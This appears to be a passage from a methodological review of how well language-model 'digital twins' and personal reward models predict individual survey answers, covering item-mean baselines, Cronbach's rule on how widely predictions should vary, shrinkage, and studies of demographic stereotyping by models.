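The interview study's correlations need more care because it calculated them across questions within each participant, as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out. That would explain why twins given only demographics correlated .73 with participants' scores on five personality traits, even though their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everybody. Adding interviews and survey answers raised the correlation only to .86, but reduced the error to 0.47.

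### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test of whether twins can predict answers to new questions. They invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. The language model GPT-4.1 acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions. Its prompt included about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers, which covered personality, cognitive tests, economic preferences and demographics.

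Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range, so close answers get partial credit. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or .833. The correlation is computed within each item and averaged over outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Within-item correlation |
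|---|---|---|
| Full personal records | .748 | .197 |
| Demographics only | .746 | .145 |
| No information about the person | .734 | .080 |
| Random answers, no language model | .629 | .001 |

Full records raised accuracy by .119 over random answers, but a model with no information about the person gained .105. The difference in accuracy between full records and demographics was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation rose from .145 to .197, however, so the additional records did improve the twins' predictions of how people differ. A correlation of .197 is still weak, because it means the predictions explain only about 4% (.197 squared) of the variation between people.

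A model with no information about the person can still have a correlation above zero because, in some studies, participants saw different versions of a question and the model's predictions varied with the version. The within-item correlation therefore removes the effect of item means only if everyone answers exactly the same question. Some of the .197 may also reflect the version rather than the person.

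The records can improve the correlation a great deal while barely changing accuracy. For a question about feeling a lack of control, they raised the correlation from .105 to .555 but accuracy only from .892 to .907. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins given full records might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so the two pairs of twins are equally accurate. But the first pair gets the average right and shows no difference between the two people, while the second gets the difference exactly right and the average one point too high. This is the same contrast as between Model A and Model B. Subtracting one point from each answer would make the second pair perfect, so the small gain in accuracy understates how much the records contributed.

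The average correlation stayed weak across the settings and models tested. Removing randomness from GPT-4.1's answers raised it to .232, the best result in the study, and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better. A summary of about 13,000 characters, a tenth of the full length, worked about as well as the complete records.

### Twins compared with the item mean

The mega-study compared twins with other language-model predictions and with random answers, but not with the average human answer. Ahn and colleagues made that comparison in four datasets. Their baseline predicts that each person will give the other participants' mean answer to each question, so it uses no information about that person. It is the survey equivalent of the best shared reward model.

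They also calculated a measure that item means can't inflate. They subtracted each item's mean human answer from people's answers and the predictions for that item, pooled all the pairs in a dataset, and squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result is the share of variance in people's deviations that the predictions can explain.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Deviations explained |
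|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, a US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a set of 210 social science experiments | Socrates, a model fine-tuned on human answers | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The item median would be even more accurate, because accuracy depends on absolute distance, and the median is the single number with the smallest average distance from a set of answers.

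This comparison also explains how two teams could test twins of the same people and disagree about how good the twins were. Twin-2K-500 compared the twins' accuracy with participants' consistency on retest, and the twins did well. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but the item mean reached 92.6%. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed papers that used language models in place of people, and found only six that compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions. None of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

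The baseline uses other people's answers to the question being predicted, which could be considered unfair because a twin is most useful for questions nobody has answered yet. Ahn and colleagues mention another team that left out such baselines for this reason. The objection is sound when choosing a method for a new question, since there is no item mean without answers. But a twin's high accuracy still doesn't show that it has learned about the individual.

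A twin's predictions can be less accurate than the item mean and still contain information about individuals. GPT-4.1's average predictions in the mega-study correlated .77 with the human item means, so the model lost some accuracy by getting the averages wrong. Those errors also reduce the share of deviations explained, which rose from 4.4% to 5.7% when the model's own item means were subtracted from its predictions instead of the human ones.

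Tests with other data mostly give similar results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models people's demographics and asked how those people would answer ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the models at best tied with the table. On the international ones, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate, and giving partial credit for near misses did not remove the gap. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, looked at whole samples instead of individuals, scoring how well artificial answers preserved the statistical structure of a survey of Lithuanian employees. The best of 37 language models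 scored 0.81, about the same as a statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers (0.82), while the real answers of the same people scored 0.89.

The revised interview study is the main exception, since its twins clearly did better on the General Social Survey than always guessing the most common answer. They had no clear advantage in five economic games, where participants could earn real money. Predicting the average choice in those games gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the twins' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29. Twins given interviews did no better than those given only demographics.

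### How much of a deviation is there to predict

If people's deviations were mostly noise, explaining 5% of them might be close to the best any model could do. Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to check this because its participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions and divided the variance in deviations into three parts.

| Part of the variance in deviations | Share |
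|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two signals add up to 61.2%, the retest ceiling for explaining deviations. The twins explained 5.3%, about a twelfth of that, so most of the variation they left unexplained was stable.

The person-by-item signal is about 8.5 times as large as the person signal, so knowing that someone tends to give high answers does little to predict how they differ from others on a particular question. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and like cilantro less. In a choice between two responses, the person signal would cancel, as a user's generosity does, so a personal reward model needs to predict the person-by-item signal. These figures come from 49 survey questions, and the person-by-item signal's share could be quite different for judgments of AI responses.

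The twins recovered about 32% of the person signal but only about 10% of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins never had, recovered 88% and 58%. The person-by-item signal is stable by definition, but a single earlier answer recovers only 58% of it because that answer also contains noise. Of the 38.8 points of noise, 37.5 concern particular questions and 1.3 come from shifts in a person's average answer. With 54.8 points of signal and 37.5 of noise in an earlier answer to a question, the expected recovery is 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, close to the measured figure. Averaging several earlier answers would recover more.

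Participants in the mega-study answered each question only once, so their signal can't be separated from noise directly. Ahn and colleagues assumed that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable there too, which implies that GPT-4.1 recovered 9.0% of the person-by-item signal. If only 40% of the variance were stable, the estimate would rise to about 16%, which would still leave most of the signal unexplained.

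### Richer records and further training

Giving the model more information about each person helps a little. In the mega-study data, with the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers removed, the share of deviations explained was 0.1% with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with full records. Both gains were real, but the hundreds of additional answers in the full records added only slightly more than the 14 demographic facts had. Asking the model to reason step by step did not raise the share above 4.4%.

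Fine-tuning the language model, which here means training it further on human survey answers, made its predictions worse in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a fine-tuned model with the original. The person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of all the variance in deviations in the mega-study, and from 5.7% to 0.5% in Twin-2K-500. The correlation between the model's item means and the human ones also fell, from .77 to .59 and from .70 to .29, in the same order.

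Fine-tuning can work when the model trains on other people's answers to the same questions. One version of Socrates explained 7.6% of deviations in the 170 studies used to train it, but only 0.7% in 40 studies left out of its training. An ordinary model without this training explained 1.5% in the first set and 1.8% in the second. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' records and their answers to the target questions. It matched 75.2% of General Social Survey answers, compared with 72.8% for the best twin without such training. These models may have learned how particular facts about a person relate to particular questions, which need not help with a new question.

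The Twin-2K-500 result is harder to explain, because the fine-tuned model did very badly even though it was trained on 500 participants from the same dataset. The dataset's creators did not report exactly how they trained the model.

### Missing information or unused information

There are two possible reasons why twins recover so little of the person-by-item signal. The records may lack the relevant information, in which case developers need to ask people different questions. Or the language model may fail to use information that the records do contain, in which case developers need a better model or better training.

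Ten of the 49 questions from Twin-2K-500 asked how strongly participants supported various policies, and another ten asked what percentage of the public supported the same policies. Most of the remaining 29 came from psychology experiments. The table gives percentages of the variance in deviations within each set.

| Questions | Person-by-item signal | Recovered by the twins | Recovered by earlier answers |
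|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Remaining questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The twins recovered about a quarter of the signal in people's own policy views and less than a hundredth of it in the remaining questions. The stable signal was almost as large in the remaining questions, so inconsistent answers alone do not explain the difference.

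Missing information would account for this contrast. The records include a person's political party and ideology, which predict well whether they support a policy, but may contain nothing as useful for predicting how they will respond to a puzzle in an experiment. Similarly, in the election survey, GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the differences between people in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

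Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others, so political subject matter can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy may depend on whether the records contain something closely related to the question. Zhang and Ma tested this by varying the information they gave twins before the twins filled in a personality questionnaire. A selection of answers closely related to the traits worked nearly as well as the full records, and occasionally better. Demographics alone did much worse.

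The interview results support the same conclusion. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the quantity of text mattered little. They also had a language model check 200 participants' transcripts for the answer to each survey question. The transcripts stated the answer for 10.5% of questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. The advantage of interviews over survey answers was largest on the questions whose answers the transcripts stated most often. For the economic games, the model found a basis for inferring the person's choice in only 5.5% of cases, and the interviews didn't improve accuracy.

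Missing information is only part of the problem, because the records behind the twins contained considerably more information about people's deviations than the language models extracted. Ahn and colleagues also applied ridge regression to these records. This is a simple statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of facts about a person, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. They fitted the weights for each question on some participants and tested them on others. In Twin-2K-500, the weighted sums explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 5.3% for the language model. In the mega-study, they explained 9.0%, compared with 4.4%.

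Ahn and colleagues stress that the comparison is unequal because the regression learned from other participants' answers to the target question. It could learn, for example, that thrifty people tend to give lower answers to question 12, whereas a twin has to infer such a connection from general knowledge. The language model may therefore have taken full account of the records and still failed to infer what they implied for that question. Chen and colleagues' lookup table had a similar advantage over their language models, because it used the same demographics but also had data on how people with those demographics answer.

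The two explanations probably account for different parts of the signal. In Twin-2K-500, the regression's 15.4% is a quarter of the 61.2% that was stable, and the language model missed most of that quarter even though the information was in the records. The other three-quarters may be absent from the records, or present in a form that a weighted sum can't capture. Researchers could narrow this down by giving a twin some other participants' records and those participants' answers to the target question. If the twin then matched the regression, its main weakness would have been a lack of information about how the records relate to the question. If it scored well above 15.4%, the records would contain more than the regression had found. If neither method improved, it would be better to ask people about things closer to what the model has to predict.

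## How far a model should tell people apart

Digital twins capture only a small part of how people differ. A developer could still make the twins' predictions vary widely from person to person, or make them nearly the same for everyone. Cronbach worked out in 1954 how to choose between these options.

### The best spread

Take one survey question, and consider how far each person's answer is from the item mean. Let σ be the standard deviation of these real deviations, s the standard deviation of the predicted ones, and r the correlation between the two. If both sets average zero, the formula that separated spread from correlation in Cronbach's components gives

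mean squared error = s² + σ² − 2rsσ

which we can rewrite as

mean squared error = (s − rσ)² + σ²(1 − r²)

Changing s affects only the first term, which is zero when s = rσ. The best spread for the predictions is therefore the actual spread among people multiplied by the correlation. Since no real predictor has a correlation of 1, predictions should vary less than people do, and a weak predictor should give nearly the same prediction for everyone.

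The table gives the error in units of σ².

| Correlation | Predictions vary as much as people (s = σ) | Item mean for everyone (s = 0) | Best spread (s = rσ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | .96 |
| .4 | 1.20 | 1.00 | .84 |
| .5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .75 |
| .8 | .40 | 1.00 | .36 |

When predictions vary as much as people's actual answers, their error is 2 − 2r times the item mean's, so they are less accurate than the item mean whenever r is below .5. The twins in the Columbia mega-study had an average correlation of about .2. With that correlation, full-spread predictions have 60% more error than the item mean, even though they contain real information about people. Shrinking each prediction's distance from the item mean to a fifth of its size brings the error to 4% below the item mean's.

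Cronbach's example was a teacher estimating pupils' IQs. She may know that IQs have a standard deviation of 16 and try to give her estimates the same spread. If her estimates correlate .4 with the real scores, her typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) would then be 17.5 points. Her error would be 16 points if she gave every pupil the average, and 14.7 if she reduced the standard deviation of her estimates to 6.4.

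Cronbach pointed out that judges' tendency to make similar estimates for different people could make those estimates more accurate, though psychologists had regarded it as a source of inaccuracy. He concluded that teachers can reasonably give pupils different arithmetic assignments, because they can judge past achievement in arithmetic quite well. But he thought it a mistake to treat pupils differently based on their creative potential in art, which is harder to judge.

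Developers can use held-out data to check whether a model's predictions vary between people by the right amount. If they do, people whom the model places one point above the mean will actually be one point above it on average. If the predictions vary as much as people's real answers but correlate with them at only .2, those people will be only 0.2 points above the mean on average. Multiplying every predicted deviation from the mean by 0.2 corrects this, although the right factor may differ between questions. The twins that recovered a quarter of the signal in people's policy views and almost none in the remaining questions should have predicted much larger differences between people on the policy questions than on the others.

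### Learning one user's preferences from a few choices

Personal reward models usually apply a version of this rule during training by penalizing large personal terms, a form of regularization. In Eldagla and colleagues' model, for example, the penalty keeps a user's personal weights small unless that user's choices provide enough evidence for larger ones. If a user has made few choices, their scores stay close to the population's.

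A simplified case shows how strongly a model should pull its estimate for a user toward the population mean. Suppose liking for formal replies has a variance of 1 across users, and each rating measures a user's liking with noise of variance 4. If both the liking and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate after n ratings gives the user's average rating a weight of n / (n + 4) and the population mean the rest. If a user's ratings average 3 points above the population mean, the estimate is 0.6 points above it after one rating, 1.5 after four and 2.4 after sixteen.

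This agrees with Cronbach's rule. Single ratings have a variance of 5 and correlate .45 with users' real liking. Weighting them by 0.2 reduces their standard deviation from 2.24 to 0.45, which is the correlation times the standard deviation of real liking, 1.

Market researchers use the same method to estimate consumers' tastes from a handful of purchases. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) explains that the standard approach, hierarchical Bayes, treats each person's tastes as a draw from a population distribution. Its estimate is a weighted average of the person's own data and the population mean, which is equivalent to a regression with a penalty for departing from that mean. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested the alternative of training a separate reward model from scratch for each user, and these models did poorly when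 they had few answers to learn from.

When a model predicts which of two replies a user will choose, the size of its estimate of the user's personal taste matters only if that taste conflicts with popularity. Suppose popularity favors reply A by 2 points, and a full-spread estimate that has a correlation of .2 with actual taste favors B by 3 points. Taken at face value, the estimate would lead the model to predict B. But the user's taste probably favors B by only about 0.6 points (.2 × 3), so the model should predict A. If the replies were equally popular, the model should predict B whether or not it reduced the estimate. A personal reward model whose estimates are too spread out therefore predicts too often that users will disagree with the majority.

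Some methods shrink estimates that can't affect choices. *PEBS* (2026) starts with a shared reward model trained on PRISM and converts its scores into predicted ratings with a separate slope and offset for each annotator. It then pulls each slope and offset toward the population average. This may improve predictions of how high someone's ratings will be, but as long as the slope is positive, every annotator's predicted ratings put the replies in the same order.

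### When people try to be accurate

Human judges can also rely more or less on what they know about people in general. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, Biesanz and Human randomly assigned some judges to receive an extra sentence of instruction, which told them that it was important to "form the most accurate impression possible for each person" (as reported in Graeff, 2019, *Seeing You From Your Point of View*). These judges had higher distinctive accuracy and lower average accuracy than the others, and they saw the strangers less positively.

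Biesanz and Human had predicted this trade-off from Kenny's 1991 weighted-average model. In this model, a perceiver's impression is a weighted average of the values they give to the target's appearance and to each thing the target does. Kenny (2021) notes that appearance counts for less as the perceiver sees more of the target's behavior. *Interpersonal Perception and Metaperception in Nonoverlapping Social Groups* (Malloy, Albright and colleagues, 1997) lists the model's other factors, including how consistently the target behaves and "extraneous information", meaning anything that influences the impression but is unrelated to the target's acts.

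The prediction follows if trying to be accurate makes perceivers rely less on general expectations and more on the target's behavior. Suppose a perceiver's general expectations have a weight of 0.9 on the average profile and, because they contain nothing about the individual, 0 on the target's deviations from it. An impression based only on a few minutes of behavior might have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. If behavior makes up 30% of the final impression, its weights are 0.78 on the average profile and 0.09 on the deviations. If behavior makes up 50%, they are 0.70 and 0.15. Distinctive accuracy rises and average accuracy falls, although the perceiver has learned nothing new about the target.

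But higher distinctive accuracy doesn't mean the instructed perceivers made smaller errors overall. The distinctive weight also rises if perceivers exaggerate the differences between people without getting better at judging who is who. By Cronbach's rule, exaggerating could make their errors larger.

Other experiments give some reason to suspect this. *Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity* (Hall, Blanch and colleagues, 2009) reports 11 experiments, with 1,369 participants, that tried to motivate students. Some students were offered money, for example, told to try hard, or warned that they would be tested. None of this improved accuracy on tests that involved nonverbal cues, though it did help students remember what people had said. In one experiment, students watched short clips of 23 people and rated how extraverted each was. Each student's score was the correlation between these ratings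 and the people's scores on a personality test, so exaggerating every difference by the same factor wouldn't change it. Motivation didn't improve accuracy in this experiment or in a similar one that used ratings of dominance.

So motivation may do more to increase how much people differentiate between others than to improve how accurately they do it. This would reconcile the two sets of results, but the evidence is thin. The extraversion and dominance experiments had only about 70 participants each, and they motivated students by making the test seem relevant to their self-image rather than by asking them to form accurate impressions. To settle the question, researchers would need to report spread and correlation separately for perceivers with and without the accuracy instruction.

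Graeff looked for an instruction that would improve distinctive accuracy without the drawback. In an experiment, 429 students watched videos of seven people, and some were asked to take each person's perspective. The instruction did not improve distinctive accuracy. Students who said they had tried or managed to take the other person's perspective gave ratings that were more positive and closer to the average profile.

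### Simulated populations that are too uniform

Cronbach's rule seems to recommend predictions that vary less than people's answers do, which researchers regard as a defect in digital twins. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews evidence that simulated survey respondents vary too little and that language models flatten differences within identity groups. In the mega-study, according to *Synthetic Personalities*, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found the same for trust in the health care system. It suggests that this may be because extreme views are rare in training data or because safety training suppresses them.

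The objection is that a population made up of reduced predictions hides minorities. Suppose 10% of people distrust hospitals enough to avoid them. If distrust follows a bell curve, and the predictions have a correlation of .2 with actual distrust and the best spread, fewer than one simulated person in a billion will distrust hospitals that much. A hospital that used the simulation for planning would conclude that these people don't exist.

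Predicting each person and reproducing a population are different tasks, with different best answers. Van Buuren (2026) demonstrates this for missing data in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?* He simulated data in which known facts explained about a quarter of the variance in an outcome, and deleted half of the outcomes at random. He then filled the gaps in two ways, with the best predictions and with the same predictions plus random noise about as large as the usual prediction error.

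| | Complete real data | Gaps filled with best predictions | Gaps filled with predictions plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share above the real 90th percentile | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with one of the known facts | .48 | .60 | .48 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Adding noise to the predictions doubled the error on individuals but restored the distribution of values in the population. Without noise, almost half of the people with very high values disappeared, even though half the data were real. Using the best predictions without noise also made the outcome look more closely tied to the known facts than it was. In a simulated electorate, this would make votes look more predictable from age or income than they are.

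Stretching the predictions until they vary as much as people do would not solve this, because each prediction would still depend entirely on the known facts, and two people with the same facts would always get the same answer. Stretching does produce less error than adding noise (1.60 versus 1.92 at a correlation of .2).

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict in a 2010 Korean survey that asked 52 people how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under each of 12 promotions. Moon and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of answers as the average change per answer needed to make their distributions match. Giving everyone the real average for each promotion reproduced the averages perfectly but was 2.67 packs away from the real distribution. Using the combined real answers from all 12 promotions as the prediction for each one was only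 0.64 packs away. The best of ten language models was 1.47 packs away. The combined answers were unusually hard to beat because the promotions had only modest effects on how many packs people said they would buy.

A realistic spread is also no evidence that a model can tell who holds which view. For instance, fine-tuning on human survey answers widened the spread of predictions but reduced their person-by-item signal. Adding random noise separately to each answer can also give each question the right spread. But people with unusual views on one question often have unusual views on others, and the noise would scatter those views among unrelated people.

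The reply also doesn't fully answer the objection, because Cronbach's rule minimizes the average error over everyone and can make predictions worse for unusual people. The table compares the expected squared error, in units of σ², for people at different distances from the item mean, again assuming that answers follow a bell curve and that predictions correlate .2 with them.

| Person's distance from the item mean | Full-spread predictions | Best-spread predictions |
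|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 2 standard deviations | 3.52 | 3.72 |

Moving the predictions closer to the mean makes them much more accurate for most people, but slightly less accurate for those more than about 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, about 7% of the population. The predictions are poor for these people either way. A higher correlation between predicted and actual judgments would help them, but that requires better information about them or better use of it. In the meantime, developers can report errors separately for people with unusual preferences, as *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* does for people with especially low or high scores on a personality trait.

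## Accuracy that comes from a person's group

A model can predict people's deviations from the item mean without learning anything about them as individuals. It only needs each person's group and the difference between that group's average and everyone else's. Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people know such averages, and much of their debate uses the term "stereotype accuracy", which Cronbach had already given another meaning.

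### One phrase, two meanings

Cronbach's "stereotype accuracy" is knowledge of item means, but other psychologists use the phrase for the correctness of beliefs about social groups. *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes* (Judd and Park, 1993) is about this second kind. To measure it, researchers might ask students to estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups, then compare the estimates with census data.

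A reward model can have one kind of accuracy without the other. It might correctly predict that most people prefer short replies but wrongly predict that older people prefer long ones. Or it might predict exactly how much more older people like long replies than younger people do, but not which length is more popular overall. The two kinds of accuracy are nearly the same only when everyone whose judgments are being predicted belongs to one group, because the item means are then that group's averages.

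### The group's part of a deviation

We can split a person's deviation from the item mean in two:

deviation = (group mean − item mean) + (person's judgment − group mean)

Suppose three younger and three older users rate the same reply. The item mean is 5, the younger users' mean is 6 and the older users' mean is 4.

| User | Rating | Deviation | Group's part | Person's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
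| Younger 1 | 8 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Younger 2 | 6 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Younger 3 | 4 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Older 1 | 6 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Older 2 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Older 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

A model that predicts 6 for every younger user and 4 for every older one has a mean squared error of 2.67, compared with 3.67 for predicting the item mean. Its predictions correlate .52 with the users' deviations, far above the average of about .2 for the twins in the Columbia mega-study. But it can't distinguish one younger user from another. Calculating the correlation separately within each age group would reveal this, because the model's predictions don't vary within a group.

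In this example, the difference between the groups accounts for 27% of the variance in deviations, and the correlation of .52 is the square root of .27. In general, predictions based only on group averages can't achieve a correlation above the square root of the group's share of the variance, even if the averages are known perfectly. That share is often small. In the American survey that Chen and colleagues used, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, so perfect knowledge of the political groups' averages would give correlations of about .32 and .12.

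Demographic information can also improve a model's predictions by identifying individuals, even if the model learns nothing about groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individual annotators would rate texts, for example for politeness or offensiveness. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for new texts rated by annotators from the training data, but mainly for annotators whose unique combination of attributes identified them. An ID number for each annotator worked much better. For annotators who weren't in the training data, demographics barely improved predictions, so a test on familiar annotators alone would have overstated what the model had learned about groups.

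### How accurate are beliefs about groups?

In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a post on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Lee Jussim argues that people's beliefs about groups are mostly accurate. He draws on more than 50 studies that compared beliefs about demographic, national, political and other groups with data about those groups. When researchers averaged many people's beliefs, the averages nearly always correlated above .50 with the data. About half of the correlations for individual people's beliefs were also above .50. Jussim notes that fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large.

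That comparison is too generous, because most effect sizes in social psychology measure how strongly one thing influences another, while these correlations measure how well a belief matches the thing it is about. A thermometer whose readings correlated .50 with the temperature would be a poor one. Averaging many people's beliefs also cancels out their individual errors, as it did for estimates of everyday norms. Still, correlations of this size would be very unlikely if people's beliefs about groups were mostly unfounded.

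Beliefs about groups can also correlate highly with real differences and still exaggerate them. Jussim accepts that Americans generally exaggerate the real differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that beliefs about national character often don't match personality questionnaire results. In *Unasked Questions*, Jussim (2018) repeats the claim that stereotype accuracy is large and replicable, but accepts that not all stereotypes are accurate.

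People can misjudge a group's variability as well as its average. *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* compared people's judgments with the self-ratings of random samples of group members. People underestimated the variability of other groups relative to their own, and overestimated how closely members of those other groups fitted the stereotype. Someone who makes this mistake will rely too heavily on the group average when judging a member, even if the average is right.

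The psychologists Bian and Cimpian raise a different objection. Jussim's evidence concerns beliefs about percentages, but people also hold generic beliefs, which are about a category as a whole and depend only loosely on numbers. Most people accept that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, though fewer than 1% do, but reject the claim that books are paperbacks, though most are. Generic beliefs need little evidence and tend to survive counterexamples. Generic statements also mislead people who hear them for the first time. When participants in one experiment learned an unfamiliar generic fact, most assumed it was true of over 90% of the category.

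Bian and Cimpian argue that people rely mainly on generic beliefs when they judge individuals. In a 2012 study by Khemlani and colleagues, both kinds of belief helped predict what people expected of an unfamiliar member of a category, but generic beliefs had a 53% larger effect.

Jussim replies that nobody has measured how many beliefs about social groups are generic, and that beliefs about ducks or mosquitoes aren't evidence of what people believe about each other. He also doubts that generic statements mean what critics assume. For example, he would agree that Alaska is cold, even though Juneau often reaches 70 degrees Fahrenheit. And he argues that people's estimates wouldn't correlate with the data if they had no grasp of the statistics.

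This last argument doesn't refute Bian and Cimpian, who accept that most people could report the statistics but doubt that people use them. Both sides could be right, because people may give reasonable percentages when a researcher asks but rely on something cruder when they meet someone. However, Bian and Cimpian have little direct evidence that this happens with social groups, and they call their own claim bold.

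Even if Jussim is right about groups, people may still judge individual members inaccurately. Someone who predicted each person's confidence in banks from the exact averages for liberals, moderates and conservatives would make predictions that correlate only about .12 with the real answers.

### Alignment by stereotyping

Language models face the same problem when developers describe a user to them by age, education and occupation. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether such profiles help models predict individuals or only make them predict the typical member of a group. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven language models answered the questions under three conditions:

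- With no information about the respondent, each model answered from its "general perspective".
- With a profile, the model had the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.
- With a dialogue, the model had a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments in place of the profile. Another language model had played the respondent.

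Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's answers and the respondent's across the 55 questions. They also calculated a homogenization rate, which is the share of respondents whose own answers were farther from their demographic group's center than the model's answers were, averaged over the six attributes. A group's center is its median answer to each question.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue |
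|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .510 | .494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .336 | .605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .599 | .550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | .400 | .614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .547 | .606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | .584 | .613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .558 | .617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles improved accuracy for five of the seven models, by between .03 and .27, and reduced it slightly for the two smallest. But these accuracies are within-person correlations, which a model can raise by predicting each item's average answer. Qwen2.5-7B reached .599 with no information about anyone, close to the best result with a profile. Llama-3.1-70B's large gain may partly reflect better predictions of the average answers, since the prompt without a profile asked for the model's general perspective and the prompt with a profile asked it to answer for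 a particular person. A comparison with the average human answers would show how much of the gain depended on the profiles' content.

Zhong and colleagues compared the homogenization rates with a human baseline of about 50%, and six of the seven models exceeded it when given profiles. They concluded that profiles improve accuracy by moving answers toward the group's center, losing what is distinctive about each person. They called this a paradox because the most accurate models tended to homogenize the most. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was more accurate with a profile and had the higher homogenization rate.

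To check that the pull came from demographics, they shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For five models, the real rate was significantly higher than the shuffled rates on all six attributes. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was significantly higher on three attributes, and Llama-3.1-8B's on only one. This is good evidence that the five models' answers depended on the respondents' groups, but it can't show that this dependence was a mistake, because a model that predicted every group's averages exactly would get the same result.

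### Why a high rate does not prove error

The 50% baseline comes from comparing each person with another random member of the same group. Either person is equally likely to be closer to the center, so the result is about 50%. That makes it a poor target for a model. Predicting someone's answers by copying a random member of their group gives twice the mean squared error of predicting the group's average.

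By Cronbach's rule, accurate predictions should also vary less than people's own answers, so they should usually lie closer to the group average. The table shows how often this would happen for the best possible predictor, where r is the correlation between a person's predicted and actual departures from the group average. It assumes that answers follow a bell curve and that a person's departures on different questions are unrelated.

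| r | Homogenization rate, one question | Homogenization rate, 55 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| .5 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| .8 | 61% | over 99% |
| .9 | 58% | 96% |

With r = 0, the predictor has no information about the person beyond the group, so it gives the group's average every time. With r = .9, it predicts the person far better than any digital twin so far, but its rate is still 96% on 55 questions. Real survey questions overlap, so 55 of them behave like a smaller number of unrelated ones, and the rates would be lower but still above 50%. The only exception is a perfect predictor, whose rate would be 0% because it would reproduce everyone's own answers and so never be closer to the center than they are.

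The profiles contained only demographics, so a model's best prediction was the typical answer of people in the respondent's groups. Qwen2.5-72B's 83.2% is therefore not proof of error. Llama-3.1-8B's answers with a profile were the least accurate of all, so its 28% doesn't show that it treated respondents as individuals.

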